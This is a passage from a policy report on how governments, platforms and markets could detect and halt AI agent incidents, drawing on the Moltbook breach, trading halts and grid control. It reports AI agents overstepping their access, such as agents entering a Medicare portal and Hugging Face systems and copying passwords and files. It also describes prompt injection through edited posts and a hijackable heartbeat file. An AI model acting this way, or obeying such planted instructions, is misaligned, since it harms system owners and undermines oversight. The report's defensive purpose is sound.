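After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to that name. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

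The disagreement over the name may be only diplomatic. But for an incident channel to work, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, including whether an agent that reads a few files and leaves qualifies. They planned a further exchange by November. Governments may keep any use of such a channel secret, so a lack of public reports would not prove that it is unused.

An official channel between governments would mainly help prevent mistakes about intent. At Albanese's press conference, a journalist asked whether a state was behind the Medicare breach. Australia could ask Altman by telephone. If an agent from an American laboratory entered a Chinese ministry's server, officials in Beijing would have good reason to suspect espionage, and a private company's assurance would do little to persuade them otherwise. A message through an official channel might be more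 convincing, especially if it came before the ministry found the intrusion itself. Either government could also use the channel to pass off real espionage as an accident, so the receiving side would want logs it could compare with its own.

### A shared record of near misses

FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that when Albanese announced the Medicare breach, he did not know about dozens of similar cases, including intrusions into US government websites. With a shared record, Australian officials could have known that the breach was part of a pattern.

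Public records of AI incidents already exist. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach as Incident 1707. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts events in the news into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. The monitor's explanations are AI-generated and do not represent the OECD's official views. For example, OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) reports that an outage affecting users in several countries caused no harm under the OECD's definition. Both records depend heavily on published reports, so they leave out near misses that companies do not disclose.

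In 2025 the OECD proposed a common format for incident reports, with 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory. If countries adopted it, one company could send the same report to several governments. The US practices invite voluntary reports of near misses to the US government but leave open how other countries would learn from them. More than 20 countries, including Australia, have signed a joint statement calling for global AI standards and human control, which could provide political backing for a common record.

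Aviation offers a model for getting companies to contribute. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and controllers, removed the names and published the lessons. People report to NASA partly because it cannot punish them. The aviation regulator also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

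Removing names would work less well for AI than for aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies training the most capable agents. A description of the test could be enough to identify the company. An international body could share the full reports with governments and publish only how the agent got past its limits. It should give each event one number so that five agencies' reports about the same agent don't look like five events.

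### What a useful notice would contain

The first notice should let the victim act within the hour, even if much is still unknown. For the Medicare breach, it could have contained:

- the portal's address, and the times of the agent's first and last known actions
- how the agent got in, and what it read, copied, changed or left behind
- which of these facts OpenAI had confirmed, which it suspected and which it had not yet checked
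- whether the agent had stopped, and whether other agents could use the same route
- what to do at once, such as closing the route, replacing passwords and saving the server's logs
- the name and number of someone with access to OpenAI's logs, and the time of the next update

The third item would have prevented the false reassurance about credentials. "We have not yet checked whether it took passwords" would have been more useful than "no evidence", because the agency would then have known to change the passwords.

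The notice should go to the system's owner and the national cyber security centre at the same time, through a channel that someone monitors overnight. The recipient also needs a way to confirm that the notice is genuine. An unexpected message urging a government agency to change its passwords looks like a scam, so AI companies and national centres should exchange contacts and signing keys before an incident.

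### Why companies and governments hold back

Security concerns are a good reason to delay publishing a flaw, but they hardly justify delaying private notice to the victim. If OpenAI had described the flaw publicly on 12 August, anyone could have used it before the agency fixed it. That risk is also why the agency needed the description. The tabled messages show that Australian officials worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. An agreed publication date would address that worry, provided that the victim cannot postpone it indefinitely to avoid embarrassment.

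Concerns about secrecy are harder to resolve across borders. To explain what an agent did, a company may have to hand over transcripts that reveal how an unreleased model works. The victim may not want a foreign company to learn which of the victim's files were sensitive. The two sides can still exchange times, addresses and file names on the first day and negotiate over the rest.

Fear of liability is probably the strongest reason for a company to delay notice. In one statement, Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long and announced that his government would seek advice on possible offences. A lawyer who read it might well advise the next company to check every fact before sending a notice. Lawmakers could bar the use of a prompt notice as evidence against its sender but still let courts use the underlying logs. A company would then gain nothing by delaying the notice, and the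 victim could still sue over the breach.

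## OpenClaw and Moltbook, where agents had no common operator

Australian officials could demand an explanation from OpenAI when an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. No company could have answered for all the agents there, because thousands of unrelated people ran them on their own computers, mostly with a program called OpenClaw. This arrangement is close to open governance, because Moltbook had a few rules for its own site but none for what the agents did elsewhere.

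### Agents on people's own computers

OpenClaw is free software that turns a language model into a personal agent. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025. The software runs continuously on the owner's computer, where it can open files and connect to messaging apps such as Signal, according to Fortune (2026). The model usually runs elsewhere. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) lists Claude, GPT and Gemini among the models that owners use, and one agent can use several. The agent's personality and standing instructions are in text files on the owner's computer, and Moltbook cannot read those files.

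One of these files, the "heartbeat", lists jobs for the agent to do regularly without being asked. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, used it to bring agents to his site. An owner installs instructions from Moltbook, which include listing a visit to the site in the agent's heartbeat. *Form Without Function* (2026) quotes an instruction to fetch a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes "and follow it". Other studies describe visits about every four hours. On each visit, the agent reads other agents' posts and may write its own.

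Moltbook could therefore use the file on its server to send the same instructions to thousands of private machines. It could have asked every agent to stop posting, but an agent could have ignored the request. An attacker who replaced the file with a malicious version could have reached every agent that kept to a half-hourly schedule within 30 minutes. Wiz, a cloud security company that examined the site, did not report that outsiders could change this file, but it found other ways to influence the agents.

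### 1.5 million accounts and 17,000 owners

Within days of its launch, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. That average means little, because the site did not limit how many accounts anyone could create. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), a researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. If one person had registered 500,000 agents, the other owners would have averaged about 59 each.

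Far fewer agents took part. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, tried to collect every public post from the first 12 days and found 34,905 accounts that had posted, about 2% of the 1.5 million. By June, the site listed about 2.9 million registered agents but only 206,839 that a human had verified. In an emergency, the number of owners would have mattered most, because somebody would have had to persuade each owner to act.

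### What the database exposed

Schlicht said publicly that he had not written "a single line of code" for Moltbook and that AI had built it. On 31 January, Wiz reported to him that a key in the site's public code let anyone read and change its database. Another security researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media reported that anyone could take control of the agents' accounts. The database contained:

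- access keys for 1.5 million accounts, which would let an outsider post as any agent
- about 35,000 email addresses
- private messages between agents, some of which included working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys

The flaw also let outsiders edit any post. This was probably the most dangerous part, because agents read posts and may mistake them for instructions. An attacker could have hidden a command in a popular post by a well-known agent. Some people were already trying something similar without the flaw. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a study that found prompt injections in 2.6% of the site's content.

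Agents also gave away secrets in public posts, so securing the database did not stop every leak. Brach and colleagues found passwords, access keys and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets in these posts.

### Did Moltbook go offline and reset every key?

Wiz first contacted Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, by direct message on X. He made the first fix at 23:29, but outsiders could still edit posts, which Wiz proved by changing one. The last fix came at 01:00, just over three hours after the first message. That was fast, but it depended on Schlicht reading his messages on a Saturday night.

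Reworked's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* reports that Moltbook went offline temporarily and reset every agent's key. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown that ended on 3 February, after which every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. Wiz's timeline includes neither a shutdown nor a reset.

Li's own data make the 44 hours hard to believe, because they include 101 comments that four accounts posted on 2 February, in the middle of the supposed shutdown. Li also says in one place that accounts directed by people came back first, and in another that agents running on a schedule did, because they "required no manual reconfiguration". That reason cannot be true if Moltbook had reset every key. The site probably did go offline for a time and reset its keys, but the length of the outage is uncertain.

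A complete reset would also have been awkward, because anyone might have copied the old keys and Moltbook would have needed another way to tell owners from impostors before issuing new ones. It could have used owners' X accounts, since they had verified their agents by posting there. BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication Keys* advised owners to change their keys "if that feature becomes available", so they may not have been able to do so themselves at first.

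A reset would have protected only Moltbook accounts. An OpenAI key copied from a private message would have kept working until its owner or OpenAI cancelled it.

### Who could have stopped what

If an attacker had edited a popular post to tell agents to email their owners' files to a stranger, several parties could have helped contain the attack, but none could have stopped all the agents.

| Party | What it could stop | What would continue |
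|---|---|---|
| An owner | Every agent on the owner's machine | Everyone else's agents |
| Moltbook | Reading and posting on its site | Emails from agents that had already read the post |
| A model provider | Its customers' use of its models | Agents that use another company's model |
| OpenClaw's developers | The weakness, in future versions | Agents whose owners do not install the update |

Moltbook could have acted fastest by deleting the post or closing the site. It could also have emailed the owners, but many would have been asleep or at work, and some may have forgotten they had an agent. Owners do not always know what their agents are doing. In February 2026, a computer science student discovered that his OpenClaw agent had created a dating profile for him without his explicit instruction.

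The model providers might have been able to stop most of the agents. An agent that read the post would normally have sent the post's text to a model, so a provider could have searched incoming requests for that text and refused any that contained it, for all its customers at once. But at least three competing companies would have had to do this on the same night, and Moltbook would have had to send them the text.

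None of this works if the agent runs on a model whose weights its owner has downloaded. No provider sees the requests, and nobody can recall the copy. OpenClaw, for example, can use DeepSeek's models, some of which anyone can download. Only the owner, or somebody with physical or legal power over the owner's machine, can stop such an agent. The largest downloadable models need expensive hardware, so many people would rent it from a cloud host, which could switch it off. It is unclear how many Moltbook agents ran this way, because the site could not detect which model an agent used.

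Banning downloadable models would also hinder defenders. In July, Hugging Face used a downloadable model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents after commercial models had refused to do so.

Governments can put pressure on owners instead. In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Such restrictions are practical when the owners already answer to the government, but they would be much harder to enforce against private individuals running agents on their own laptops.

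### How much people directed the agents

Screenshots of Moltbook agents founding a religion or declaring hostility to humans spread widely in the first week. They are poor evidence of what agents do on their own, because Wiz found that the site could not check whether a post came from an AI agent or a person using a simple script.

Li tried to separate the two by timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas one prompted by a person should post irregularly. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of six widely shared themes, including the religion,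 began with a clearly autonomous account.

These percentages are rough, because OpenClaw runs on computers that people switch off. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, except for one gap of 44 hours when its owner's laptop is off. Over 20 gaps, it would score about 1.45, and Li would call it human-influenced although nobody had prompted it. A person who wrote posts and sent them on a timer would count as autonomous. Li also found no link between an account's timing and signs of human involvement in its posts, and relied on the doubtful shutdown as the main check on the method.

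Other evidence points to substantial human direction. Brach and colleagues cite a study in which activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, though that might partly reflect when people's computers were on. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days of activity, warns that claims about agents' behaviour should be cautious because it is uncertain who was posting. People probably directed a large share of the activity, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

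*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds that Moltbook's agents barely adapted to feedback or to one another, and that none stayed influential for long. OpenAI's agents did assign one another work for days in July, but they had similar tasks and a reason to cooperate. Moltbook therefore gives little support to fears that unrelated agents will organise themselves whenever they meet.

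Human direction does not make the agents easier to control, because a person who loses one account can open another. Li found that four accounts, which seemed to be working together, wrote 32% of all comments in the first days, nearly all of them on 5 February. The four accounts then almost disappeared, which Li attributes to action by the platform. New accounts partly replaced them, and one of these posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours.

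### Restricting what an agent may do

Reid and colleagues see two options for open environments, either restricting an agent or having it deal only with others that follow the same standards. The two options lead to almost opposite kinds of agent. Reid and colleagues wrote for organisations and left dealings between personal agents to future work, but both options can be adapted to a site like Moltbook.

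A tightly restricted agent can do little damage, whichever agents it interacts with. Reid and colleagues give the example of Buddy, an agent that helps customers of the Australian hardware chain Bunnings choose products. A customer could send their own agent to talk to Buddy, but even a hostile agent could achieve little if Buddy can only answer questions about the catalogue.

An owner can restrict an agent today without anyone else's agreement, but doing so makes the agent less useful. People install OpenClaw because it can check them in for flights, deal with customer service and manage their accounts, and each of these jobs needs access that an attacker could misuse. Restricting an agent also takes some skill, especially when the software is permissive by default. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, did not automatically turn on the sandbox that isolates untrusted code.

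A middle course is to limit the size of any loss. An owner could let the agent read email but only draft replies, or give it a prepaid card with €50 on it. These limits protect the owner much better than they protect other people, since an agent with no money can still send thousands of fraudulent messages.

### Building trust through many overlapping bodies

An agent that deals only with trusted counterparties can keep its broad abilities. The trust would come from what Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance, in which several independent bodies each provide part of the oversight. One might issue identities to agents, another might record their past dealings, and a third might check the tools they use. Agents join voluntarily and can then recognise other members.

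Verified identities would have helped on Moltbook. If each account had been tied to a verified person, 88 recommendations from one owner's agents could have counted as one. Closing an account would have been more effective if its owner could not open another, and victims could have found out whose agent had harmed them.

Somebody would have to pay for this system. Secure websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically, but agents have no equivalent. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body could set one up with government funding, though none has taken on the job. The system would also cover only those who join. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but an OpenClaw agent on a home computer has no company to issue it one, and its owner may prefer to stay anonymous.

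The bodies would also become targets. A register that connects agents to verified people would be more sensitive than Moltbook's list of owners, which leaked within days of the site's launch. Anyone who can obtain many identities can manipulate records of past dealings, and Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they summarise an agent's reputation. Reid and colleagues know of no reputation system in use that solves both problems.

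For now, most owners are safer if they restrict their agents, and identity checks are worth the trouble mainly for larger deals. The French purchasing company could let its agent spend up to €200 on returnable parts from an unknown seller, but require a verified identity and a person's approval above that. A small seller using OpenClaw might lose some business, at least until it gets an identity that the buyer accepts.

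## Trading halts and kill switches in financial markets

Unlike Moltbook, which could not identify who was behind most of its accounts, a stock exchange takes orders only from firms it has admitted, and it can stop all of them from trading within seconds. Markets rely on circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically when prices cross a set limit, and on kill switches, which stop one firm's system or cut it off from the market on command. Much of what people know about both comes from two accidents in the United States.

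### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update cost Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg. This left Power Peg unable to stop by itself, which did no harm while it was switched off.

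In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order marker, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to the servers over several days but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

When the market opened at 9:30 am on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left owning about $3.5 billion of shares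 it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

### What Knight's staff did not know

The first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of staff from about 8:01 am, an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to find the fault afterwards.

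When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. The account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen showed positions without the limits that applied to them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of what it showed was wrong.

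Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Rolling back a bad update is often sensible, but this rollback made the seven servers behave like the eighth, because they still held Power Peg and incoming orders still carried the flag.

The old software had been harmless for nine years only because no order carried the flag. Removing the update brought the software back when orders did carry it. A company that restores an earlier version of an agent could have the same problem, because the older agent will receive today's messages and permissions, which nobody has tested it with.

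Comparing the files on all eight servers would have revealed the missing update and the old code. But that takes time, and Knight was losing an average of $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the router required no diagnosis, but according to the SEC, Knight's technical staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

An automatic limit would have been faster still. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the router almost immediately. A limit that low might also have stopped the router on ordinary busy days, but even a $200 million limit would have taken effect in under a minute and a half. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies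 in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them.

Knight had also had a less costly warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and quoted prices based on it on Monday morning, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders too. OpenAI's repair of its package server in July 2026 was similarly narrow.

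### Five seconds in the futures market

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the fall to a fund manager's order to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and trade only on the Chicago exchange CME.

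The fund's selling program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 pm, after 13 minutes, it had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

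At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised (quoted in Drum, 2010). The E-Mini began to recover, followed by SPY, a fund that tracks the same index.

Five seconds is too short for a person to assess a market. The pause mainly interrupted programs that were reacting to one another and gave others time to enter or cancel orders. CME Group (2010) says the pause led to the rally that restored the market. The timing supports this, but CME was praising its own safeguard, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it.

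The regulators' advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked well, but thought five seconds could be too short if big news was driving prices, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. That concern is sensible, because traders would have needed time to work out what shares were worth if a large bank had just failed. In May 2010, they mostly needed a moment to return to a market that had run out of buyers.

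The pause also didn't switch off the fund's selling program, which kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising. An exchange can temporarily refuse orders, but only the firm running a program can switch it off.

### Shares that kept falling

Individual shares trade on many exchanges and private venues, and CME's pause applied to none of them. Around 2:45, many trading firms' own systems stopped quoting because prices were moving strangely. Each firm's decision to protect itself was reasonable, but together these decisions left some shares with almost no buyers.

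An order to sell "at the market" takes the best bid available, however low. For some shares, the only bids left were stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as one cent that firms posted to meet a duty to quote, not to trade. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, normally worth about $40, traded at one cent at about 2:47, more than a minute after the futures had begun to recover. According to the joint report, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values moments earlier. The agencies' outline, reprinted in Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, links these "absurd" prices to a loss of liquidity, the supply of buyers and sellers ready to trade.

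The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing automatic trading in a share after a sharp price move, so that people could step in. Slides from the SEC (2010) record that it was taking effect more often from 2:00 pm. Orders could still go to other venues, where there might be even fewer buyers. Some venues had also declared "self-help", which lets an exchange bypass another that responds too slowly.

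A halt at one venue can therefore calm trading there, and the calm may spread to closely linked products, as it did from the E-Mini to SPY. But a halt cannot bring back buyers who have withdrawn elsewhere, and it may send orders to venues less able to handle them.

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades that were at least 60% away from earlier prices. They could do this because they recorded every trade and their members had accepted rules on obvious errors. But a buyer who had paid 41% of the normal price kept the shares, while one who had paid 39% lost them. Cancelling trades also discourages people from buying in a falling market, when buyers are most needed, because their purchases may later be cancelled. CME Group asked for uniform standards, set in advance, and for an end to stub quotes, which the SEC banned later that year.

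### Limits for the whole market and for single shares

The United States has had a market-wide circuit breaker since 1988, but it did not trigger in the Flash Crash of 2010. Its lowest threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell about 9% at worst. Since 2013, the thresholds have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close.

Suppose the index closed at 5,000 yesterday. If it falls to 4,650 today, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes. If it later reaches 4,350, trading stops for another 15 minutes. Neither halt applies after 3:25 pm, since the market closes at 4:00. If the index falls to 4,000 at any time, trading ends for the day.

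Individual shares have their own limits, which move with the price. For most large companies, trades must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes during most of the day. If that average is $100, nobody can sell below $95 or buy above $105. These limits would have kept Accenture from trading at a cent in May 2010. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes on every US exchange, so traders can no longer avoid a pause by sending orders to another venue, as they could in 2010.

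These limits respond to prices, so they can miss a firm whose trading is ruining it. Knight was buying some shares and selling others, and its trades did not push the whole market down by 7%. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, but the effect was smaller in most of the 154 stocks. Stopping Knight required a limit on the firm's own activity.

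### Limits for trading firms

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that look wrong or exceed preset limits. The rule also applies when customers direct their own trading under the broker's identity. For a fleet of AI agents, the equivalent of the broker would be the last company an order passes through before it takes effect, such as a payment processor.

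The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A duty to have a stop mechanism achieves little if reviewers check only the mechanisms that already exist. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the required yearly certificate without noticing a drafting error. The certificate said that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, instead of saying that its controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

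European Union rules that took effect in 2018 are more explicit about emergencies. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it uses. It must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. Most companies with AI agents could not yet meet an equivalent standard, because their agents' actions are spread over suppliers' websites, email and other services that have no common cancel command.

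Even in a market, cancelling orders would have only partly solved Knight's problem. Many of its orders became trades almost at once, which left little to cancel, and the router would have kept sending new ones until the firm blocked its output. Knight would then still have had to deal with the shares it had bought, much as a company that stops its agents has to deal with their half-finished purchases.

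### Whether halts calm markets

A halt gives people time to find buyers, check for errors and take in the news. But a threshold that everyone knows can speed up a fall, which economists call the magnet effect. If the index is down 6%, a fund that needs cash today has a reason to sell before trading stops at 7%, and its selling pushes the index closer to that threshold.

China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known warning about circuit breakers. Its new breaker halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening, then reached 7% within a couple of minutes of trading resuming. The breaker had closed the market twice in four trading days, and the regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

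This looks like a magnet effect, and the narrow gap between the 5% and 7% thresholds probably made it worse, since anyone who failed to sell before the first halt had little room to sell before the second. But the weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders also gave investors reasons to sell. The episode is better evidence against placing two thresholds close together than against halts in general.

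The American circuit breaker did better in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 hit the first threshold, a 7% fall, on four days but never reached the second, at 13%. On 18 March it recovered somewhat after the halt and closed 5.2% down. On the other three days it closed below the level at which trading had stopped, and on 16 March it lost 12%. The halts did not reverse the falls, but they did not start a rush to the second threshold either. An industry working group concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, though the group included the exchanges that run the breaker.

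Research on price limits for single shares is also mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices on Taiwan's stock exchange rose faster as they approached the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster as they approached the lower one. This is a little reassuring about panics, because a magnet effect would do the most damage when prices are falling.

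Many small trading halts can interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so traders struggled to price funds while some of those shares were not trading, and to trade the shares while the funds were paused.

Halts happen only on bad days, and nobody can observe the same day without a halt, so neither the Chinese nor the American experience is a controlled experiment. The evidence supports widely spaced thresholds and a pause that covers every linked venue, but it is weaker on how long a halt should last.

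AI agents could make a magnet effect stronger, because they can continuously calculate how close they are to a threshold and act within seconds. Suppose an online marketplace pauses sales of a part when 90% of the stock is gone. A thousand purchasing agents that know this rule all have a reason to buy at 89%. The marketplace could instead limit how much each buyer may order as stock runs low, which would remove most of the benefit of being early.

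### Central banks and AI trading agents

The Bank of England has considered an emergency stop for AI trading but has not proposed one. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea on 30 June 2026 at a forum in Sintra. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she says the Bank's simulations can explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". These would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

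The Bank of England had already told members of parliament in April that it was working with authorities in other countries to test how AI agents might affect trading. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the tests focus on herding, in which many agents make the same trade at once. The Bank was replying to a parliamentary committee that had accused it of taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

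On 30 September, Popowicz (2026) appeared under the headline *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, used a broader term in the words quoted in The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. He wrote that formal regulation might come later, but that "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention must come first". A point of intervention could be a kill switch, a spending limit or a broker's check.

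There is still time to test before writing rules, because trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, according to Breeden. She also warns that this could change quickly, and that involving a person in every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic.

Simulations suggest that the type of AI matters. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a European Central Bank bulletin that gives its authors' own views, describes experiments in which AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. If enough of them withdraw, the fund can fail, so each has to guess what the others will do.

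Some of the investors used Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method. They all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive if everyone left. Withdrawing always brought a small payment, while staying sometimes brought nothing. Each bad experience made staying look worse, until the investors stopped trying it and so never learned that it could pay off.

Investors based on large language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund was in middling condition, identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, and some withdrew while others stayed. Giving each model its own imperfect information about the fund made their predictions more alike. Q-learning investors did not respond to that information.

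The bulletin suggests that circuit breakers may help curb excessive withdrawals, but the experiments did not include one. The results suggest that a pause, by giving investors time to receive news, could help language models settle on the same view, though that view might be to sell. A pause would do little to stop Q-learning investors that ignore the news and have already learned to leave. In *Ex Machina*, the paper behind the bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied a single fund, so their results can guide what to test in a real market but do not forecast how one would behave.

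A switch that stopped only AI agents would need a label on every order showing whether an AI agent had sent it. It would also remove AI buyers along with AI sellers, and if AI agents supplied most of the bids, that could leave shares without buyers, as happened when firms withdrew in May 2010. Halting trading for everyone for 15 minutes is cruder but avoids both problems.

### What other fleets lack

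Halts and kill switches work in markets partly because of how markets are organised.

| Feature of markets | What it makes possible | The position of most other agent fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Registered members | An exchange can trace an order to a firm and cut the firm off | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents were attacking it |
| Central venues with common rules | One pause can stop trading in a share on every exchange | An agent that loses access to a marketplace can turn to email |
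| Measurable prices | A computer can detect trouble from one number | No single number distinguishes a harmful fleet from a busy one |
| Standard orders | A firm can cancel everything unexecuted with one command | A sent email or a copied file leaves nothing to cancel |

Registration is probably the easiest feature to copy. A marketplace could require every purchasing agent to name a responsible company and a person on duty, much as an exchange does with its members.

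Deciding what to measure is harder. A marketplace could limit orders per minute or total spending, which would catch a fault like Knight's. But OpenAI's agents did much of their damage in July 2026 by reading passwords and copying files, which can involve very little traffic. A limit low enough to catch that would also stop a lot of ordinary work.

For AI agents in general, the payment system is the closest equivalent to a central trading venue. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a blog post by Bank of England staff, considers cutting off an agent's access to payments, since agents often have no single physical switch. An agent could hold cryptocurrency instead, but it would usually need ordinary money to hire people or buy goods, and regulated firms handle much of the exchange between the two. The post leaves open who would control this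 access. A central bank could hold emergency powers over cases that threaten financial stability, a consumer regulator could register agents' wallets, or a new authority could do both.

Cutting off payments would stop a purchasing fleet within minutes, but it would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they did not need to buy anything.

Markets are also easier to halt safely than some agent fleets. Exchanges close every night and weekend, so investors are used to being unable to sell for hours, and a 15-minute halt rarely endangers anyone. A fleet that schedules ambulances has to run continuously, and stopping it for 15 minutes could endanger patients.

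## Electricity grids and the 2003 North American blackout

An electricity grid has to run continuously, so its operators cannot pause it to look for a fault the way a stock exchange can pause trading. Instead, they rely on a chain of command, which is one of the few working examples of a coordinating authority. A few people are allowed to order independent companies to change how much power they produce or, as a last resort, to cut off customers.

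### Who gives orders on a shared grid

A company on a shared grid cannot confine its problems to its own part of the grid. The grid stores very little electricity, so production has to match demand at every moment. Power also flows along every available path, whoever owns the lines. When one line fails, its load moves to other lines almost at once.

Plant and line operators run the equipment. A balancing authority, called a control area in 2003, matches production to demand within its territory. A reliability coordinator watches a wider region, which may contain dozens of balancing authorities, and directs them in an emergency. Some coordinators own no lines. North America had about 140 control areas and 18 reliability coordinators in 2003, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

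The main safety rule is that the grid must always be able to survive the loss of its most important line or generator. After such a loss, operators have 30 minutes to prepare for the next one. Suppose three lines each carry 600 megawatts (MW) and can carry up to 900. If one fails, the other two carry 900 each, and no customer notices. But a second failure would put 1,800 MW on the last line, so operators have 30 minutes to halve the total flow. They can raise output at power stations closer to the customers or disconnect some customers.

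### Ohio on 14 August 2003

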